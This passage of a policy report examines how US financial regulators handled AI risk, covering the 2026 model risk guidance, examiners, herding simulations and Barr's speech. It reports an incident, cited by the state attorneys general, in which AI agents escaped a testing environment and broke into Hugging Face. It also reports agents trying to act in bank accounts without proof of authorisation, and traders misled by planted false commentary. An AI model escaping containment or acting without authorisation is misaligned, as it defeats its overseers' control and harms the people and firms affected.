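On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced this guidance. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering work and the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance is meant to let banks match their effort to the risk. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance*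 (2026). KPMG's *Model Risk Management* says supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance unless poor risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or a breach of the law.

The revised guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving," as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including these two types, before considering further steps.

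The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks using the excluded systems must still meet the general expectations for risk management and governance that apply to all banking organisations. There are also practical reasons to delay detailed instructions. The old method of comparing forecasts with outcomes works well for a model that predicts a default rate, but a chatbot's summary of a contract contains no forecast to check. Detailed instructions written in 2026 might also soon be out of date.

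The guidance excludes only generative and agentic AI, so it presumably still covers a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applicants. It does not cover a generative model that reads the same applicants' documents. Banks therefore have detailed advice on the kind of model they understand better, but must rely on general principles for the kind the Council thought especially hard to check. American Banker concluded that the guidance left bankers to sort out many of their concerns about AI for themselves.

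### Examiners, attorneys general and the Financial Stability Board

Supervisors have since filled part of the gap through bank examinations. By June 2026, regulators were asking about AI during routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In October, six people familiar with the matter told reporters that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026).

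The OCC (2026) also published a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence," including agents. It applies to credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service, among other uses. Examiners can sort systems into tiers by risk, and consider whether a person approves an agent's actions or only watches and steps in when needed. The framework has sections on testing, outside vendors and extensions to model risk management, so it covers much of what the April guidance left out. It creates no new rules for banks.

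In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued that examiners could already do a lot with the tools they had. If he is right, the Council's 2023 view that existing rules could cover AI looks reasonable, provided that examiners apply those rules.

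In a letter to congressional leaders dated 23 September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to do more and regulate AI immediately. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) quotes their warning that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system." Their main example was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They called for federal oversight of safety testing and a government-led response to incidents, and wanted states to keep their power to oversee the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026).

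The letter was aimed mainly at AI developers. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, connected it to bank regulation, noting that federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance while the attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because a bank examiner can ask how a bank controls an agent it has bought but has little say over how the developer trained and tested it.

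The Financial Stability Board also went further than the US guidance. It called for closer oversight of AI agents in October, and in 2026 it set out 12 sound practices for financial firms' use of AI. The Board treats agents as a present concern, while the April US guidance leaves them for later. The Board cannot bind US banks, and the US guidance is not binding either.

Examiners' effectiveness will depend partly on what they may do when they find a problem. In October 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism. She warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep ahead of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Before criticising a bank for barely testing a new AI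 agent, an examiner may now have to link the lack of testing to an unsafe practice or a breach of the law.

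## How the report was received and what critics said it left out

### Gensler's objection

SEC chair Gary Gensler voted for the 2023 report and agreed with what it said about explainability, bias and accuracy, but he thought it missed a larger danger. On the day the Council approved the report, he pointed out that bank examiners work on one bank at a time, however good their tools are.

AI needs so much data and computing power that big suppliers have a large advantage, and Gensler thought one or a few could come to dominate. American Banker's *FSOC raises alarm on financial stability risks from AI* reports his point that the US already had in effect one search engine and three large cloud companies. Firms that built on the same model, or bought data from the same source, would receive the same signals and might all act on them at once. Some would not know that they shared a model or data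 source. FSOC's minutes record his example of regional banks and mortgage servicers, which may be several steps down the supply chain from the company that made the model.

Gensler had held this view for years. In November 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, he and Lily Bailey published *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, which he cites in a footnote to the SEC's *Remarks before the Financial Stability Oversight Council*. According to Kohli (2026) in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, they warned that herding might increase if financial firms all used similar models based on deep learning, which is machine learning with large neural networks.

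The Council had also heard the argument from others. Five weeks before the vote, Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023) reported that central banks were already thinking about such risks. It quoted Bank of England staff, who had written that if several firms traded with black-box models, neither the firms nor their supervisors could easily predict the effect on markets.

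In a hypothetical example, ten funds each use a model with a 5 percent chance of giving a false sell signal in any quarter. The table compares three cases: each fund has its own independent model, two independent models serve five funds each, or all ten funds share one model.

| | Ten models | Two models | One model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given fund sells by mistake in a quarter | 5% | 5% | 5% |
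| Average number of mistaken sales per quarter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Five or more funds sell together | Once in about 16,000 quarters | Once in about 10 quarters | Once in 20 quarters |
| All ten funds sell together | Once in about 10 trillion quarters | Once in 400 quarters | Once in 20 quarters |

The funds make the same number of mistakes in each case. With ten models, the mistakes nearly always come one or two at a time, and other investors can easily buy what the funds sell. With one model, all ten funds sell together about once every five years, and prices may fall far enough to hurt investors who made no mistake.

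A reviewer at any one fund would see a model that is wrong in one quarter out of 20, whichever column the fund is in. Even a perfect review would not reveal what the other nine funds had bought. This is why Gensler told the Council that the guidance on model risk needed updating but that an update would not be enough. He wanted the agencies to study how firms across the financial system depended on the same models and data, but he did not propose a specific rule.

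### Experiments with AI traders

Real models fall between fully independent and identical, and since 2025 researchers have tested how similarly they behave, mostly in simulations. Some of the results are evidence against Gensler's view.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated classic herding experiments with language models as the participants. Each participant gets a private hint about what an asset is worth and can also see what others have done. People often ignore their own hint and copy the crowd. The AI agents relied mostly on their own hints and made more rational decisions than people do. Hansen and Lee concluded that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles, although the agents did herd when told to maximise profit and following others was the rational choice.

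But these experiments test a different kind of herding from the one Gensler described. Each participant gets a separate hint, so an agent that trusts its own hint acts independently. Gensler worried that everyone would get the same hint, in which case agents that trust their own information would still all act alike.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, came closer to testing his concern. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining trading still moved together across models, and more so for pairs of more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If this holds more widely, buying from different suppliers may give less protection than it seems to. However,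 the seven models yield only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent observations would.

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for one asset, with AI traders alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As AI traders replaced the random ones, the price followed the asset's true value more closely, so similar behaviour helped when the models were right.

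The researchers then gave every AI trader the same false commentary, which said that the asset's estimated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were AI, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the level in a market of random traders. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time, down from 100 percent with neutral commentary. The test was harsh because the commentary told the models to trade on the lower value and nobody in the simulation contradicted it.

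In May 2023, a fake, AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media and caused share prices to fall, according to CBS News' *Government report for the first time identifies AI as potential risk* (2023). Prices recovered quickly, perhaps because enough people checked whether the picture was real.

### Shared models or shared rules

One way to measure similarity is by the number of independent decision-makers a group is equivalent to. For *N* agents whose decisions have an average correlation of ρ, that number is *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), so ten agents count as ten if their decisions are uncorrelated and as one if they always agree. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which by this formula means an average correlation of about 0.68. That is much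 closer to the table's last column than to its first.

Kohli used the same measure in a simulation of AI agents that manage money for ordinary investors, based on the returns of 20 large US stocks from 1990 to 2022. One provider accounted for about 80 percent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. If investors' agents were equally concentrated, their views would be equivalent to those of about two independent investors, no matter how many clients they served. Spreading the clients evenly over many providers would raise that number only to about 3.5.

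Yet this similarity did not cause market-wide selling in the simulation. Agents that shared a view mostly moved money between stocks, which crowded them into the same ones but had little effect on the overall market. The large falls came from automatic safety rules, such as one that sells shares when prices become too volatile. If 100,000 clients have the same trigger, they all sell on the same day, even if their models disagree about which stocks are good. In the worst 1 percent of five-day periods, AI agents pushed the market down 1.47 to 1.90 times as far as an older type of automated adviser that reviewed each account about once a month.

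Varying the triggers, spreading sales over several days and pausing trades when too many agents were active at once cut the worst falls by 63 percent. Using more model providers made almost no difference.

Part of this result may come from how Kohli built the simulation. Each client has a fixed target share of stocks, and the agent's assessments can shift the portfolio only modestly around it. An agent with a negative assessment of the whole market could therefore sell few stocks, whereas the funds in the table sell as soon as their model produces a sell signal. Concentration still matters if an attacker breaches a provider's systems. Kohli found that one compromised provider would cause about 5.7 times as much damage at current concentration as in a diversified market.

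Other researchers are more pessimistic. Meng and Chen, in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), model a market in which people lose skill as they hand decisions to AI, so firms cannot easily return to human judgment when the AI goes wrong. Their model predicts that risk grows faster than AI adoption, and they tested this on the holdings that large investment managers report to the SEC, according to *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026). The same paper describes work by Qiu and Han, who argue that AI forecasts can look varied in calm times and converge under stress. If so, a regulator who measured their variety on an ordinary day could be falsely reassured.

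This research supports Gensler's broader point better than his specific one. A shared model may or may not cause firms to sell at the same time, and it sometimes makes prices more accurate. But checks on single firms will probably miss the cause, whether it is a model, a false story or a common safety rule.

### Barr's speech of November 2026

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who had attended the 2023 meeting by video, returned to Gensler's argument in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), a speech he gave in Milan on 16 November. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he said that traders who relied on a few models trained on overlapping data might respond to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated data could then disrupt markets. Reuters reported in *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks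 to financial system* (2026) that he was also concerned that self-learning algorithms might manipulate markets.

Barr added that firms did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously. Similarly, in the British survey of 2026, fewer than one in ten firms expected agents to execute trades within a year. Herding by such agents is therefore mostly a future risk, and its omission from the Council's 2023 report had probably done little harm by 2026.

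Barr also described a danger that neither Gensler nor the Council's AI section had raised. An AI agent managing a customer's savings could detect that a bank looks weak, or that another pays more interest, and move the money at once. In the 2023 bank runs, customers had to hear the news and move their money themselves. If many of them had agents monitoring the same signs, a bank could lose its deposits overnight. EconoTimes reports that major banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without proof that the customers had authorised them.

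By then, 87 percent of contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's latest Financial Stability Report named AI as a salient risk. Reuters's account of the survey lists worries about cyberattacks, complicated financing and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint, but not about herding by AI traders.

### The price of AI assets

The 2023 AI section also leaves out the risk that investors have paid too much for AI companies. Much of Barr's speech was about this risk. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), he said AI companies had more than $3 trillion in obligations that did not appear on their balance sheets, such as long data centre leases, energy contracts and guarantees of the resale value of equipment. That figure is a maximum, not an expected loss. The seven largest AI firms were also likely to have more than $800 billion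 of ordinary debt by the end of 2026.

Barr was less worried about direct losses, because debt still financed a limited part of the boom and the largest banks had plenty of capital. He was more concerned about hedge funds that had borrowed heavily. For example, a fund with $10 million of its own money might borrow $40 million and buy $50 million of AI shares. If the shares fall by 10 percent, the fund has $45 million of shares and only $5 million of its own money left. To restore its original five-to-one ratio of shares to its own money, it has to sell $20 million of shares, which pushes the price down further for other funds that hold them.

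Officials disagree about how closely the AI boom resembles past bubbles. In November 2025, Federal Reserve vice chair Philip Jefferson said it lacked the hallmarks of the dot-com bubble, according to Treasury Today's *Fed governors explore AI financial-stability risk* (2025). Treasury analysts sounded more worried in a draft report that the news outlet NOTUS obtained in 2026. According to PYMNTS's *US Treasury Report Warns AI Bubble Could Trigger Economic Shockwaves* (2026), they wrote that AI firms were more deeply tied to the economy than dot-com firms had been, so a downturn would spread to private lenders, chip makers and utilities. They did not predict an immediate crash.

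The Council's omission of borrowing is easier to excuse than its omission of herding, which Gensler pointed out. The 2023 section was about how financial firms use AI, and much of the borrowing came later, but the argument about herding was already three years old.

### Chopra's complaint

In a statement about cloud computing and AI, Rohit Chopra, director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, objected that it was "not enough to draft reports" and that regulators also had to act, according to Orrick's *FSOC report highlights AI, climate, banking, and fintech risks; CFPB comments* (2023).

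At the meeting, Chopra told the Council that large technology firms had natural oligopolies in several businesses. They ran the cloud systems that finance depended on, were moving into payments, and might supply the AI models that would make many of the industry's decisions. No nonbank financial company was under designation at the time. Chopra wanted the Council to make clear that its designation power was "not dead letter," American Banker reported.

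Designation might work for a technology firm that runs a large payment system, and Chopra mentioned the Council's separate power over payment and clearing. But designation probably would not cover a company that only sells AI models, so Chopra's complaint about inaction was more convincing than his remedy, at least for AI.

### Press, law firms and industry

AI was a secondary topic at the meeting. Eleven members commented after the staff presentation, but according to the minutes, only four mentioned AI: Gensler, Chopra, acting Comptroller of the Currency Michael Hsu, and Rostin Behnam of the CFTC. The others spoke mostly about banks, housing, credit unions and the Council's work in general.

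News outlets reversed that emphasis. CBS News put AI in its headline but spent much of its article on Silicon Valley Bank, commercial property and other risks. Bloomberg's Condon (2023), in *Janet Yellen is worried about AI’s potential threat to U.S. financial stability*, wrote that the report made few specific proposals and gave agencies and firms only vague direction, which is a fair description of the AI recommendations. He also criticized the section on bank runs for offering no specific proposal to deal with their speed.

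American Banker said that the report warned of herd behaviour, but the AI section contains no such warning. The same article describes Gensler as going further than the report by raising the risk. Readers may therefore have thought that the Council had already accepted his argument.

Law firms reacted more calmly. In a January 2024 memo, Davis Polk presented AI as one of several changes from the previous year's report. Others included a new way of grouping banks and more attention to insurance, which the firm also counted as newly listed. It told clients that existing requirements might already cover AI, and that Gensler and Chopra had shown interest in using their own agencies' powers over it. That was probably more useful to a bank's lawyers than the annual report's warning, because those agencies could bring cases.

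The day after the vote, the American Bankers Association's magazine, ABA Banking Journal, ran a short item titled *Regulators add AI to list of financial stability risks* (2023). It quotes the Council on explainability, data and vendors but neither welcomes the listing nor objects to it. Banks had little reason to oppose the listing, since it imposed no new duty on them.

### Congress

Yellen testified on the annual report to House and Senate committees in February 2024. These were the yearly hearings that the law requires, not a response to the AI listing.

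Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, wanted to go further than the Council. In December 2023 they introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which would have made part of the Council's advice to itself a legal duty. It would have required the Council to coordinate regulators' response to AI threats to financial stability and to look for gaps in their rules and examination standards. It would also have given the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the National Credit Union Administration more power over outside suppliers, as the Council had asked. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.
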